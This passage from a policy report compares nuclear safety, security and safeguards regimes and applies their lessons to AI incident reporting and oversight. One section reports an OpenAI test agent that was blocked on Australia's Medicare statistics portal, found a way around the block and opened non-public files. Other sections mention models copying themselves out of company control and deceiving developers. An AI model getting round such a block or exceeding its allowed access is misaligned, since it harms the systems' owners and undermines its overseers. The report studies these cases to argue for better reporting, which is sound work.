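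The IAEA set up its Incident and Trafficking Database in 1995. States report to it voluntarily, with no binding deadline, when nuclear or other radioactive material has left regulatory control. A national contact point fills in a form, and the IAEA shares the details with the contact points in other member states and with a few organisations such as Interpol. Everyone else sees only totals and general descriptions.

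The database holds 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). States judged 359 of them, nearly 8%, likely to involve trafficking or malicious use. About 68% probably did not, and the intent behind the remaining 24% is unknown. The IAEA (2025) counted 147 incidents for 2024, of which 3 were probably malicious and 21 were unclear.

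The total has since grown by 236, although some of those reports may concern earlier years. It includes 730 thefts and attempted thefts. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) reports that more than half of the thefts happened during authorised transport, and that the share was nearly 70% in the past decade. Officials can publish this pattern without describing the specific vehicles or locks involved.

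### Why the channels are separate

Suppose an operator discovers that a common make of emergency pump seizes in cold weather. Every plant with that pump needs to know the model, the temperature and the part that failed, and publishing those details does not make the pump more likely to fail. Now suppose thieves discover that a common make of fence sensor misses anyone who crawls. A detailed report would help other plants replace the sensor, but it would also help other thieves until the sensors were replaced. Police may also want the details kept secret so that suspects don't learn what investigators know.

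Full safety reports are also restricted, partly because operators write more candidly about their mistakes in reports that journalists will not read. Security details become much less useful to an attacker once every site has fixed the weakness, so there is then less reason to keep them secret. The IAEA's advisory groups on safety and security recommend making more non-sensitive information available in both fields.

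### When nobody knows the cause

Separate reporting channels work badly if staff have to choose one before they know what happened. On 5 August 2014 the turbine at Doel 4, a Belgian reactor, lost its lubricating oil and overheated, and the reactor shut down automatically. The oil loss could have been an ordinary leak, but the operator then found that someone had deliberately opened a valve and drained the oil. The reactor stayed shut until December, and investigators never identified the culprit.

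If managers mistake sabotage for a breakdown, they may repair the machine, destroy the evidence and leave the saboteur at work. If they make the opposite mistake, they may keep the details secret while other plants run with the same fault.

Both nuclear channels allow for uncertainty. A state can send an early notification with only an assumed cause. The trafficking database has a group for incidents where "there is insufficient information" to tell whether the act was malicious (IAEA, *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)*). That group holds about 1,100 incidents, three times as many as the malicious group, so intent often remains unclear after the investigation. An AI reporting form should also let the reporter mark intent as undetermined.

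### What AI laws require

The EU's AI Act has two sets of reporting duties. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have had to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines in days. The second set covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and will apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

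| Rules | In force | Who receives the report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | August 2025 | The EU's AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 or later | A national authority | 2 days for critical infrastructure or widespread harm, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
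| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

None of these laws has a separate channel for reporting attacks. The European deadlines depend on the harm, whatever caused it. The code's five-day limit covers both the theft of a model's weights and a model copying itself out of the company's control. California lists unauthorised access to weights and loss of control over a model as different kinds of incident, but developers report both to the same office by the same deadline, and only if someone is injured or killed. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. New York largely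 follows California's definitions.

A single reporting channel suits AI because a developer may need weeks to tell whether an agent malfunctioned or an outsider hijacked it. Deciding who gets to read the reports is harder. California exempts them from its public records law and will publish anonymised summaries from 2027. This protects security details, but other developers may have to wait a year to learn about a fault their own models share.

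### The OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 OpenAI was testing an agent by having it research public spending on medicine. The agent tried the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When it was blocked from some of the information there, it found a way around the block (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). It opened non-public files, but according to OpenAI it saw only aggregate statistics and internal file names, not patients' records.

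The later delays are known from emails and texts tabled in Australia's parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out.

| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal. It is still 18 June in the United States. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of past tests. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. |
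| 11 September | Staff notice the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness, tell the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber defence, and take the portal offline. |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach. |
| 24 September | The government announces it. |

The break-in was an accident for OpenAI, since nobody had told the agent to do it, and an intrusion for Services Australia, but both treated it as a technical security problem. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing that staff had seen "a technical situation" and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. Services Australia spent its first week checking and fixing the portal. It had not contacted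 the AI Safety Institute by 19 September, when an adviser to its minister asked whether it had. Fixing the portal did not explain why an agent under test had broken into a government website, and the institute was the body best placed to ask.

Australia had no law requiring AI developers to report such incidents. Most of the systems described above would have missed this incident even if they had applied. The dates below assume that OpenAI learned of the breach on 12 August.

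| System | Would it have covered the breach? | Latest date for a report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Doubtful. The model was unreleased and the harm slight, but it might count as a serious cybersecurity breach. | 17 August |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No. A general research agent is not a high-risk system. | None (27 August if it were) |
| California | Probably not. Nobody was hurt, and there is no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI. | None (27 August if covered) |
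| New York | Probably not, for the same reasons, even if the law had been in force. | None (15 August if covered) |
| A copy of the early notification convention | Probably not. The harm was too small. | At once, if covered |
| A copy of the trafficking database | Yes, as unauthorised access. Australia would have filed the report, once it knew. | No deadline |

Under these laws, the report would also have gone to Brussels, Sacramento or Albany, and none of the laws requires a developer to warn the government whose website its agent has entered. The early notification convention is better designed in this respect, because a warning goes to the affected state through a contact point that is always staffed.

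A short deadline could not have removed most of the delay either. About eight weeks passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, another four before it sent the email, and another nine days before the prime minister's office heard. A five-day rule would have shortened only the middle period. Kwon accepted that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Ordinary data breach laws are therefore little use here, because they put the duty to report on the organisation that was broken into, while the developer has the logs and has to look through them.

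OpenAI waited because it wanted more facts. Kwon now says it is better to give notice "even with partial information", which the early notification convention has required since 1986. He also said the company now monitors training in real time, and that it told the New South Wales government about a later breach within 48 hours. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It would support mandatory reporting, which Australia is considering.

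A regulator could require a first notice within 72 hours, sent to one office and to the affected party, and accept "cause unknown" as an answer. Safety and security staff would both read it. They could keep the portal's weakness secret until the portal was offline, which in this case took five days from the email, and then publish what the agent had done and which controls had failed to stop it. The published part could go in the incident registry that scientists called for in an open letter in October 2026. Even events as minor as this one should be reported, because the next agent to work around a refusal may find more valuable data than statistics.

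### A channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, but have not yet said publicly how they will do it. Earlier talks went badly. People who attended talks in Switzerland in 2024 told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026).

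After Presidents Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, confirmed the agreement. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still spoke of an agreement to establish the channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing public on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two governments had scheduled their next AI talks for 27 November.

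Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. He points out that both governments first need laws requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling the other side. The Medicare case supports him, since the US government could not have warned anyone about a breach that OpenAI had not yet found. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. That distinction helps in deciding how to respond, but a government may have to send or answer an alert before it can tell which has happened.

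The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same difficulty with nuclear weapons, and in a 1971 agreement they promised to notify each other immediately of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk starting a war. Neither had to establish the cause first. Similar wording would work for the AI channel, though each government would still have to decide whether to believe the other. A warning that an agent has escaped is more credible if it arrives before the victim has noticed the intrusion, which is another reason not to wait for a full explanation.

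## Building a safety culture and a security culture

A reporting channel works only if people are willing to use it. An employee who expects punishment will hide a mistake, and a guard who thinks nobody would attack the site may not report a hole in the fence. Nuclear regulators call the attitudes and habits that prevent this "safety culture" and "security culture". The two have much in common, but they differ in how workers should treat colleagues and information.

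### Two definitions

INSAG, the expert group that advises the IAEA on nuclear safety, introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. People soon used the term in different senses, so the group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). A safety culture is the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that gives safety issues "the attention warranted by their significance" as an overriding priority. Managers set clear duties, provide training and reward staff sensibly. Staff also need to be alert and use their judgement, because people who follow good procedures mechanically can still miss a danger.

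The idea of a security culture grew out of the review of the physical protection convention. The 2005 amendment lists it among the convention's principles, which say that every organisation involved in physical protection should give it "due priority". The IAEA's 2008 guide, *Nuclear Security Culture*, defines security culture as the characteristics, attitudes and behaviour that support and enhance nuclear security. The IAEA bases it on the beliefs that a credible threat exists and that nuclear security is important.

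Staff need constant reminders that a security threat is real. Plant workers see small faults all the time, which show them that equipment fails, but most guards will never see an attack.

### What each culture asks of a worker

Suppose a technician realises she left a pump room door unlocked overnight. Both cultures require her to report it. In a safety culture, she would also tell her colleagues so that they avoid the same mistake. In a security culture, she would tell only the security staff, because an intruder could use the information.

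| Situation | Safety culture | Security culture |
|---|---|---|
| The worker makes a mistake | Report it so that others can learn from it | Report it to the people who need to know |
| A colleague behaves oddly | Ask whether he is tired, ill or badly trained | Also consider whether he means harm, and report it |
| Someone asks how a system works | Explain it | Check that the person is authorised to know |
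| An alarm goes off for no obvious reason | Find out what has failed | Assume that someone may be there until a check shows otherwise |

Safety culture and security culture differ less over punishment than one might expect. INSAG wanted managers to treat errors mainly as a source of experience. It accepted discipline for gross negligence or repeated failings, but not in a form that would encourage people to hide errors. The IAEA similarly recommends milder sanctions for security violations that staff report themselves, and advises managers to ask what went wrong instead of who was wrong. That advice is harder to follow in security, where investigators may need to identify the person responsible, as when someone drained the turbine oil at Doel.

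Both cultures also need a questioning attitude, careful work and two-way communication between staff and managers. They depend heavily on leaders, since employees notice whether a manager shows her badge at the gate or delays a restart because of a safety concern.

### What went wrong at Y-12

The break-in at the Y-12 uranium site in July 2012, described earlier, is a well-documented failure of security culture. Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year and had a reputation as one of the most secure sites in the United States. *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), by the US Department of Energy's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, describes how the guards responded.

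The three activists set off several alarms as they cut through the fences. An officer inside the uranium building checked the area with a movable camera, which was against the rules. The camera showed the activists at work, but the officer did not notice them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. When the activists hammered on the wall, officers assumed they were maintenance workers. The first officer to drive to the scene noticed them only when they walked up to the vehicle to surrender.

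False alarms help explain this behaviour. Suppose a site has 20 false alarms a day and one real intrusion in ten years. Guards will hear about 73,000 false alarms for each real one, and a guard who assumes that an alarm is false will almost always be right. No amount of training is likely to keep people alert for long under those conditions, so managers also have to reduce false alarms, as Y-12 began to do after the break-in.

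The managers had become used to faults too. A fixed camera covering the area where the activists got in had been broken for about six months. Y-12 had not classed its cameras as critical, although at least one similar site had, so repairs could wait. Managers received a daily list of faulty equipment but never assessed the faults' combined effect. They relied on guards to make up for broken equipment, and one official said cost could make such stopgaps permanent.

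Responsibility was also divided between one contractor that ran the cameras and sensors and another that supplied the guards. Federal officials believed that the rules for overseeing contractors prevented them from insisting on repairs. Money was also short. According to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2023), a separate Energy Department review found that headquarters had recommended cutting the number of alarm technicians when Y-12 had asked for more.

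Security Magazine's *Audit Finds Multiple Security Lapses at Y-12 Nuclear Facility* reports that Y-12's general manager and the leaders of its guard force lost their posts after the break-in. In *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle*, the Project On Government Oversight, an American watchdog group, called for a guard's reinstatement and blamed larger systemic failures. The officers made serious mistakes, but their managers had tolerated broken cameras and constant false alarms, and dismissing a guard would not have fixed those problems.

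### How assessors measure a culture

Assessors can't observe an attitude directly, so they look for its effects. The IAEA's *Self-assessment of Nuclear Security Culture in Facilities and Activities* covers four methods: surveys, interviews, reading documents and watching people work.

A survey can reach the whole staff cheaply and show, for example, that night-shift workers trust their managers less than day-shift workers do. But employees may give the answers they think managers want. Interviewers can ask for examples and follow up vague answers. INSAG suggested asking whether staff follow procedures even when a quicker method is available, and whether they stop to think when something unexpected happens. Observers can see what people actually do, but people tend to behave better when watched. Documents such as repair records are harder to embellish, and INSAG's indicators included overdue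 work and the time that safety systems are out of action.

The IAEA's 2008 model of security culture has 30 characteristics and 120 indicators, according to *Cultivating Vigilance Culture* (Kader Ibrahim and Naz, 2024). Some indicators are easy to check, such as whether top managers visit guard posts at weekends. Others, such as whether staff take professional pride in their work, depend heavily on the assessor's judgement.

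The evidence that good survey scores predict good performance is limited. A 2014 paper by Stephanie Morrow and two colleagues compared survey answers from almost every American nuclear power site with the sites' safety records. Sites with better survey results tended to have better records at about the same time, but the relationship with later performance was less certain. It is also unclear which came first, since working at a plant with frequent breakdowns may lower people's opinion of its management. The records mostly concern minor events, because serious accidents are too rare to study this way.

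The evidence is even weaker for security, because attacks are rare and operators keep many test results secret. Y-12 received high performance ratings before the break-in, but those ratings drew on reports that relied on the contractors' own assessments. An outside review in May 2012 found a high probability of detecting intruders, but it covered only the alarm system, not the people who had to respond to its alarms.

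Staff can also cheat. The Energy Department's Office of Inspector General reported that a department inspector, while inspecting Y-12 after the break-in, found a copy of a test for guards in the patrol vehicle of the official escorting him. A sample of guards was due to take the test the next day.

Culture assessments are more useful for finding problems for managers to investigate than for certifying that a site is safe, because a good result may only mean that employees know the right answers.

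### One culture or two

In 2023 the IAEA's advisory groups on safety and security recommended combining the safety and security cultures into a single "integrated culture". They accepted that separate cultures had been necessary while security was becoming a priority. But both exist to protect people and the environment, and in any one plant both depend on the same leaders. The groups also thought security suffered because people in the field shared too little information, so staff did not understand the threat or how their organisation dealt with it.

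The groups were less definite about how far to go. In one passage they favoured closer coordination and said only that they did not rule out a joint culture in the long term, but in their recommendations they called for an integrated culture to replace the two separate ones.

The argument for keeping two cultures starts from their different demands on staff. In its 2008 guide, the IAEA said that safety and security cultures coexist and reinforce each other, but that deliberate acts call for different attitudes and behaviour, including confidentiality. If managers tell employees to be both open and discreet without explaining when each applies, cautious employees may say nothing. Security could also get too little attention in a merged programme, as it can in a merged regulator. Alternatively, engineers who learn to suspect their colleagues may stop admitting mistakes to them.

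The IAEA reported that participants in the 2018 meeting on safety and security did not reach a consensus, and that some states intended to keep their existing arrangements. World Nuclear News' *INSAG highlights links between safety and security* (2019) notes that some states still had separate safety and security cultures, and that participants suggested joint training and exercises. These would help employees in each field understand the other without requiring them to adopt all its habits.

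Y-12 offers some support to each side. Safety habits would have helped, since a good safety engineer would have objected to a camera that stayed broken for six months. But an engineer who hears hammering at night may reasonably think it is maintenance, whereas a guard has to consider an intruder. It seems best for safety and security to share leaders, protection for people who report problems and an intolerance of broken equipment, with separate training on threats and secrecy. This is a judgement from cases, as no controlled comparison of the two approaches supports it.

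Either approach needs to limit secrecy. At the British conference in 2013, Andy Spurr of EDF Energy argued that safety and security both need openness if people are to use their judgement. The European Nuclear Society's account adds that secrecy must never be a cover for incompetence.

### Reporting and secrecy inside AI companies

AI companies have reasons to want both cultures. They need researchers to admit when a test goes wrong and also to keep model weights and training methods secret. Public evidence of how well companies manage this is mostly anecdotal.

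In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the terms. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven leading developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Outsiders can check what a published policy promises staff, but not whether staff trust it.

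Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has prohibited developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on what they have done in response. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, whereas everyone in a nuclear plant is supposed to report problems. An AI engineer with other duties may be the first to notice that an agent has left its test environment, but would have to rely on more general whistleblower laws.

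AI companies have become more secretive. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted information about sensitive projects to small groups of staff, who had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it. This makes theft harder, but it can prevent a safety researcher from hearing about a fault. A regulator could allow such restrictions on condition that at least one member of the safety staff has access to every project.

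The case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, shows why some suspicion is necessary. He began copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account in 2022, and Google did not discover this until late 2023. According to prosecutors, another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google office in the United States while Ding was in China, which made it look as though he was at work. The colleague may have seen this as a small favour. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

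### What an AI regulator could assess

A regulator can require a company to have a security culture. *Security culture*, published by Hungary's nuclear regulator, the HAEA, explains how to comply with the country's rules on the subject. An AI regulator could do the same, but it should be wary of demanding a minimum survey score, because companies would soon learn to produce one. It would learn more from records and tests that are hard to fake.

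| Sign to look for in a nuclear plant | What an AI regulator could check |
|---|---|
| Cameras waiting for repair | How long monitoring tools have been out of action |
| Frequent false alarms | How many alerts staff dismiss as false, and how long they spend on each |
| Workers reporting their own mistakes | How many incidents staff reported before monitoring detected them |
| Response to a drill | Whether staff act on a planted alert or refuse a fake request for restricted files |

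If most alerts are false, OpenAI's staff will get used to dismissing them, as the guards at Y-12 did, while still easily meeting the company's 30-minute limit for checking them.

Planted alerts would reveal this if there were enough of them. If staff respond correctly to all 20 of 20 planted alerts, the regulator can be 95% confident only that they miss fewer than about 14%. Showing that they miss fewer than 1% would take about 300 correct responses in a row. The regulator should choose the timing and include nights and weekends, and staff should not know which alerts are tests.

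The regulator also needs to interview employees without their managers present, and to accept reports from contractors as well as permanent staff. Confidentiality agreements should not prevent anyone from telling the regulator about a danger. The regulator would need security-cleared staff and secure systems to receive these reports, so that employees can report faults without putting the model weights at risk.

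## Settling conflicts among the three

Even staff with good habits cannot follow two rules that contradict each other. For example, a guard may have orders to keep a door locked, but an operator needs to go through it in an emergency. Nuclear operators and regulators have learned to look for such conflicts before they cause harm. They started late, and they still look mainly for conflicts between safety and security, not those involving safeguards.

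### Two kinds of access

Sanders and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory trace these conflicts to restrictions on access. Security staff restrict access to information, and safety and security staff both restrict the access to nuclear material that inspectors need.

Sanders, Pope and colleagues later qualified their point about material in *The Functional Interactions Among Safety, Security, and Safeguards (3S)* (2019), noting that all three functions sometimes need access to it. A safety engineer has to examine a container, as an inspector does, and one visit can serve both if they share their measurements.

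In 2015 the team reviewed each clause of the two model safeguards agreements and judged whether it could conflict with security, help it, or do both. They then did the same for safety.

| Provision | Effect on security | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring and recording material | Helps | Helps |
| Contents of accounting reports | Conflicts | Helps |
| Inspectors' access to material and information | Both | Both |
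| Inspections with advance notice | Helps | Helps |
| Unannounced inspections | Conflicts | Conflicts |
| Managed access (Additional Protocol) | Conflicts | Conflicts |

Five paragraphs of the comprehensive safeguards agreement were coded only as conflicting with both safety and security. One allows unannounced inspections, and another lets a state withdraw material from safeguards for uses such as submarine propulsion. The other three concern the planning and conduct of inspections and the services a state provides for inspectors.

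Sanders and colleagues acknowledge that this coding is subjective and depends on the plant. Some of their results are odd. They coded a paragraph of the comprehensive agreement on protecting confidential information as helpful, but coded an Additional Protocol article on a similar subject as a conflict. They also coded managed access as a conflict, although its purpose is to settle one. In 2019 they recommended that experts from all three fields do the coding together. The tables are a good agenda for such a meeting, but the number of conflicts in them is not a meaningful measure.

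### Clashes at real sites

On 9 June 1985 the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio lost the water supply to its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Operators had to run through the plant to restart pumps and open valves by hand, and some of the equipment was behind locked doors. They restored the flow after about 12 minutes, and the fuel was not damaged. NRC investigators concluded that the locks could have seriously hampered the operators.

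In December 1986 a pipe burst at the Surry plant in Virginia and fatally burned four workers. Water and steam also short-circuited a card reader, and key cards stopped opening doors across the plant. A lock that opens when its electronics fail lets workers out but may let an intruder in. Many plants use doors that anyone can open by hand from the inside, which lets workers escape but doesn't help a rescuer trying to enter.

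On the evening of 11 March 2011, staff at Fukushima Daiichi broke the lock on a gate between units 2 and 3 so that vehicles could reach the damaged reactors. The earthquake and tsunami had blocked other routes.

Security staff want to install software updates quickly, while safety engineers want to know first how an update will affect the plant. Incidents at two plants support both concerns. In January 2003 a computer worm got into Davis-Besse's network through a contractor's connection and disabled a safety display for nearly five hours. An update that would have stopped the worm had been available for six months. The reactor was already shut down, so the failure did little harm. In March 2008 an engineer at the Hatch plant in Georgia updated a computer on the office network and restarted it. The restart reset data in the control system, which treated the missing readings as a drop in cooling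 water. The reactor shut down automatically and stayed offline for two days.

**Public information.** In October 2001 the NRC took its whole website offline, then restored it in stages without documents that might help an attacker. From 2004 it also withheld nearly all its documents on Nuclear Fuel Services, a Tennessee plant that makes navy reactor fuel from highly enriched uranium. In March 2006 about 35 litres of uranium solution leaked there and could have pooled in a way that started a chain reaction. The public learned of the leak only when the NRC reported it to Congress more than a year later. After members of Congress objected, the NRC released many of the documents. The NRC had erred by withholding whole files when only some of their contents were sensitive.

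Too much openness can also compromise security. At the IAEA's 2018 meeting on safety and security, participants said that authorities in some countries must publish a new plant's preliminary safety report, which may describe its layout in detail. They also warned that answers to several harmless questions can together reveal sensitive information.

Unannounced inspectors have to pass the same searches as expected visitors, but security staff cannot prepare for them in advance. Even an ordinary entrance check can cause a dispute. In October 2019 a detector at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant signalled that an IAEA inspector might be carrying traces of explosives. Iran refused her entry and cancelled her accreditation, and the IAEA disputed Iran's account. Outsiders could not tell whether the alarm was genuine, so a state and an inspectorate should agree in advance on how to repeat such a test.

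### Measures that help more than one function

Some structures serve both safety and security. A reactor's containment building, usually made of thick reinforced concrete, keeps radioactive material in during an accident and protects the reactor from an attack. Since 2009 the NRC has required designers of new reactors to assess what would happen if a large airliner hit the plant.

Security planners also use safety analysis to decide what to guard. A planner may not know which pump a saboteur would have to destroy to melt the fuel, but the engineers who analyzed the possible accidents do. The IAEA's advisory groups on safety and security describe how planners use this knowledge to choose a plant's "vital areas", which get an extra layer of alarms, barriers and access control. The list of vital areas would be just as useful to a saboteur, so the engineers have to keep some of their results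 secret.

That secrecy can make plants less safe. In 2002 the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for fires and explosions that destroyed large parts of a site, as an aircraft attack might. Operators bought portable pumps and practised cooling the fuel without normal power, which would also help after a flood. The NRC told Japan's regulator about these measures before 2011, but the regulator did not tell the power companies. The Japanese parliament's commission on Fukushima thought the measures might have prevented the accident.

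### Reviewing a change before making it

The United States has a specific rule, 10 CFR 73.58, for finding conflicts between safety and security. The NRC introduced it as one of the changes in *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009), which followed the attacks of September 2001.

The NRC's *Safety/security interface requirements for nuclear power reactors* obliges an operator to assess and manage possible harm to safety, security and the emergency plan before it changes the plant or its security. This applies to planned and unplanned work, and to new procedures as well as new equipment. If the operator finds a potential conflict, it must tell the staff concerned and take measures to compensate, according to FindLaw's version of the requirements.

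Suppose a security manager wants to put a locked gate across a corridor. A safety engineer reviews the plan and finds that, in one possible accident, an operator would have 20 minutes to close a valve on the far side. The walk takes 12 minutes and closing the valve takes five, which leaves three to spare. Waiting for a guard to unlock the gate would add four minutes, so the operator would be too late. If the operator carries a key, the gate adds only half a minute, and an intruder still has to break through it. The manager can install the gate, provided somebody keeps track of the keys and the operators practise using them.

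The NRC's *Managing the Safety/Security Interface* (2015) advises operators on carrying out such reviews. People who know each field should take part, and operators can use a standard set of questions to pick out the changes that need a closer look. Examples include a trailer that blocks a camera's view, a chemical tank beside a guard's firing position, and a route to firefighting equipment that crosses the guards' line of fire. The document also advises operators to consider how cybersecurity measures affect the safety analysis, a check that the Hatch update needed.

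Under a separate process for safety changes, operators can skip the usual evaluation for some modifications that will last less than 90 days. They must still check the effect on security before starting, because an attacker could exploit a gap of only a few minutes. At least every 24 months, operators must also audit how they manage conflicts between safety and security.

It is hard to tell how well the rule works. In the NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review*, staff found no known problems with the advice, but they assessed only the document and did not count the conflicts it had prevented. The rule covers only safety and security at operating power reactors, so it doesn't require anyone to check whether a new wall would block an IAEA safeguards camera.

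The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements*, published in June 2026, proposes replacing many detailed security rules around this one with goals that operators could meet in their own way. The commission estimated that this would save the industry between $557 million and about $1 billion over 30 years. Plants would then differ more from one another, and a conflict found at one might not exist at the next, so reviews of individual changes would matter more.

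### Someone to decide

A review can find a conflict without settling it. The NRC asks operators to have a way to resolve competing interests, but its advice does not specify who decides. American rules are clearer about emergencies, when a senior operator with an NRC licence can suspend a security measure if doing so is immediately necessary for public safety and no adequate alternative is apparent.

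An attack makes the choice harder. If a fire breaks out in a switch room while intruders are still in the building, the safety staff will want firefighters inside at once, and the guards will want to find the intruders first. The police may also want to preserve evidence. Participants at the IAEA meeting thought that a single authority or designated person who understands both safety and security should make the high-level decisions in such cases. They also wanted staff to compare changes to the security plan and the emergency plan before putting either into effect.

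Joint exercises show whether these arrangements work. The participants thought it crucial to practise emergencies that begin with an attack, although they had difficulty gathering enough staff and persuading senior managers to take part. Mishra (2013), in *Nuclear Safety-Security-Safeguards*, adds that attackers may wait for a natural disaster to weaken a plant. An exercise could therefore begin with a flood and introduce intruders an hour later, when most of the staff are busy with pumps.

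### Zaporizhzhia under occupation

In March 2022, Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine, the largest nuclear power station in Europe. Ukrainian staff continued to run it under military control. That October, Russia declared the plant its property and set up a company to operate it. Ukraine's operator and regulator remained legally responsible for the plant but no longer controlled it.

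Safety rules are written for a plant that a licence holder can run and a regulator can inspect. At Zaporizhzhia, the regulator recognised by most countries could not get in. Security rules rely on guards to hold off attackers until help arrives, and leave anything resembling an act of war to the state's armed forces. Ukraine's forces had lost the site, and the occupiers controlled its gates. In 2023 IAEA staff saw mines between the inner and outer fences. Mines might deter intruders, but the IAEA said placing explosives there was inconsistent with its safety standards and security guidance.

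Safeguards were less affected. Inspectors continued to check the fuel under Ukraine's safeguards agreement and found no sign of diversion. But the main danger was a release of radioactive material, which safeguards do not address.

The containment buildings did help. In April 2024 a drone struck the dome of unit 6 without breaching it, though a heavier weapon might have done more damage. The power lines had no such protection, and by October 2025 the plant had lost all outside power ten times, the last time for about a month. During these outages it relied on diesel generators to keep the fuel cool. All six reactors had been shut down since 2022, so the fuel gave off less heat and staff had more time to respond.

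The IAEA improvised its response to the war in Ukraine. Director General Grossi set out seven conditions for nuclear safety and security in wartime, including reliable outside power and staff who can work without undue pressure. From September 2022 the agency kept a small team at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. The team could report what it saw but had no power to make either army withdraw. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions restricts attacks on nuclear power stations, with exceptions, but nuclear inspectors do not enforce it.

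### Why the IAEA still has two sets of guidance

The IAEA could reduce conflicts by writing its safety and security guidance together. In 2009 a joint task force set out a long-term plan to merge the two series under a single Commission on Safety and Security Standards. According to the agency's advisory groups, the merger had not happened by 2023.

The groups did not give an outright reason, but they described several obstacles. The leading safety document sets out general principles, while its security counterpart lists what a state's security system should contain. The groups thought this list could not be turned into principles, so a merged document would still need a separate part for security. The approval procedures differ too. The Board of Governors approves all the safety requirements but only the leading security document, and a senior official approves the rest of the security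 guidance. A merger would probably give the Board either more say over security or less over safety, and some governments could object to either change.

The task force's more modest proposals also made a merger less urgent. The IAEA created a committee for security guidance and began checking drafts in each series for conflicts with the other. The advisory groups still think a common process would probably work better and use fewer resources.

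Safety and security can share documents where their subject is the same. More than 140 states have committed politically to follow a code that covers both the safety and the security of radioactive sources. The IAEA's emergency requirements apply whether the cause is an accident or an attack. More documents of this kind would bring much of the benefit of a merger without forcing every security rule into the format of a safety standard.

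### What three AI overseers would need

An AI regime with separate overseers for safety, security and safeguards would need joint review of changes from the start, and the inspectorate should take part. Joint review is needed because a limit on outgoing data might stop safety staff from receiving an agent's logs, or a software update might disable an inspector's meter. AI companies update their software too often for three bodies to approve every change, so the overseers should use a short list of screening questions to identify the few that need review, with a deadline for each answer. One named official should settle disagreements among the overseers, and each developer should have someone on duty who can suspend a security measure in an emergency. The overseers should remove secrets from safety reports instead of withholding the reports, write joint guidance on shared subjects such as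 logs, and hold exercises in which participants don't know at first whether they face an accident or an attack. They should also agree on who takes charge if a government or an army seizes a data centre and its legal operator can no longer control it.

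## Designing facilities for all three from the start

A designer can avoid some conflicts between safety, security and safeguards by moving a wall on a drawing. Once the plant is running, its owner can usually settle a conflict only by adding a procedure or paying for building work. The IAEA calls planning for inspections at the design stage safeguards-by-design. Before construction, the designer, the future operator, the state and the agency discuss where staff will measure nuclear material, where inspectors will attach seals and what their cameras must cover.

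### What to decide at each stage

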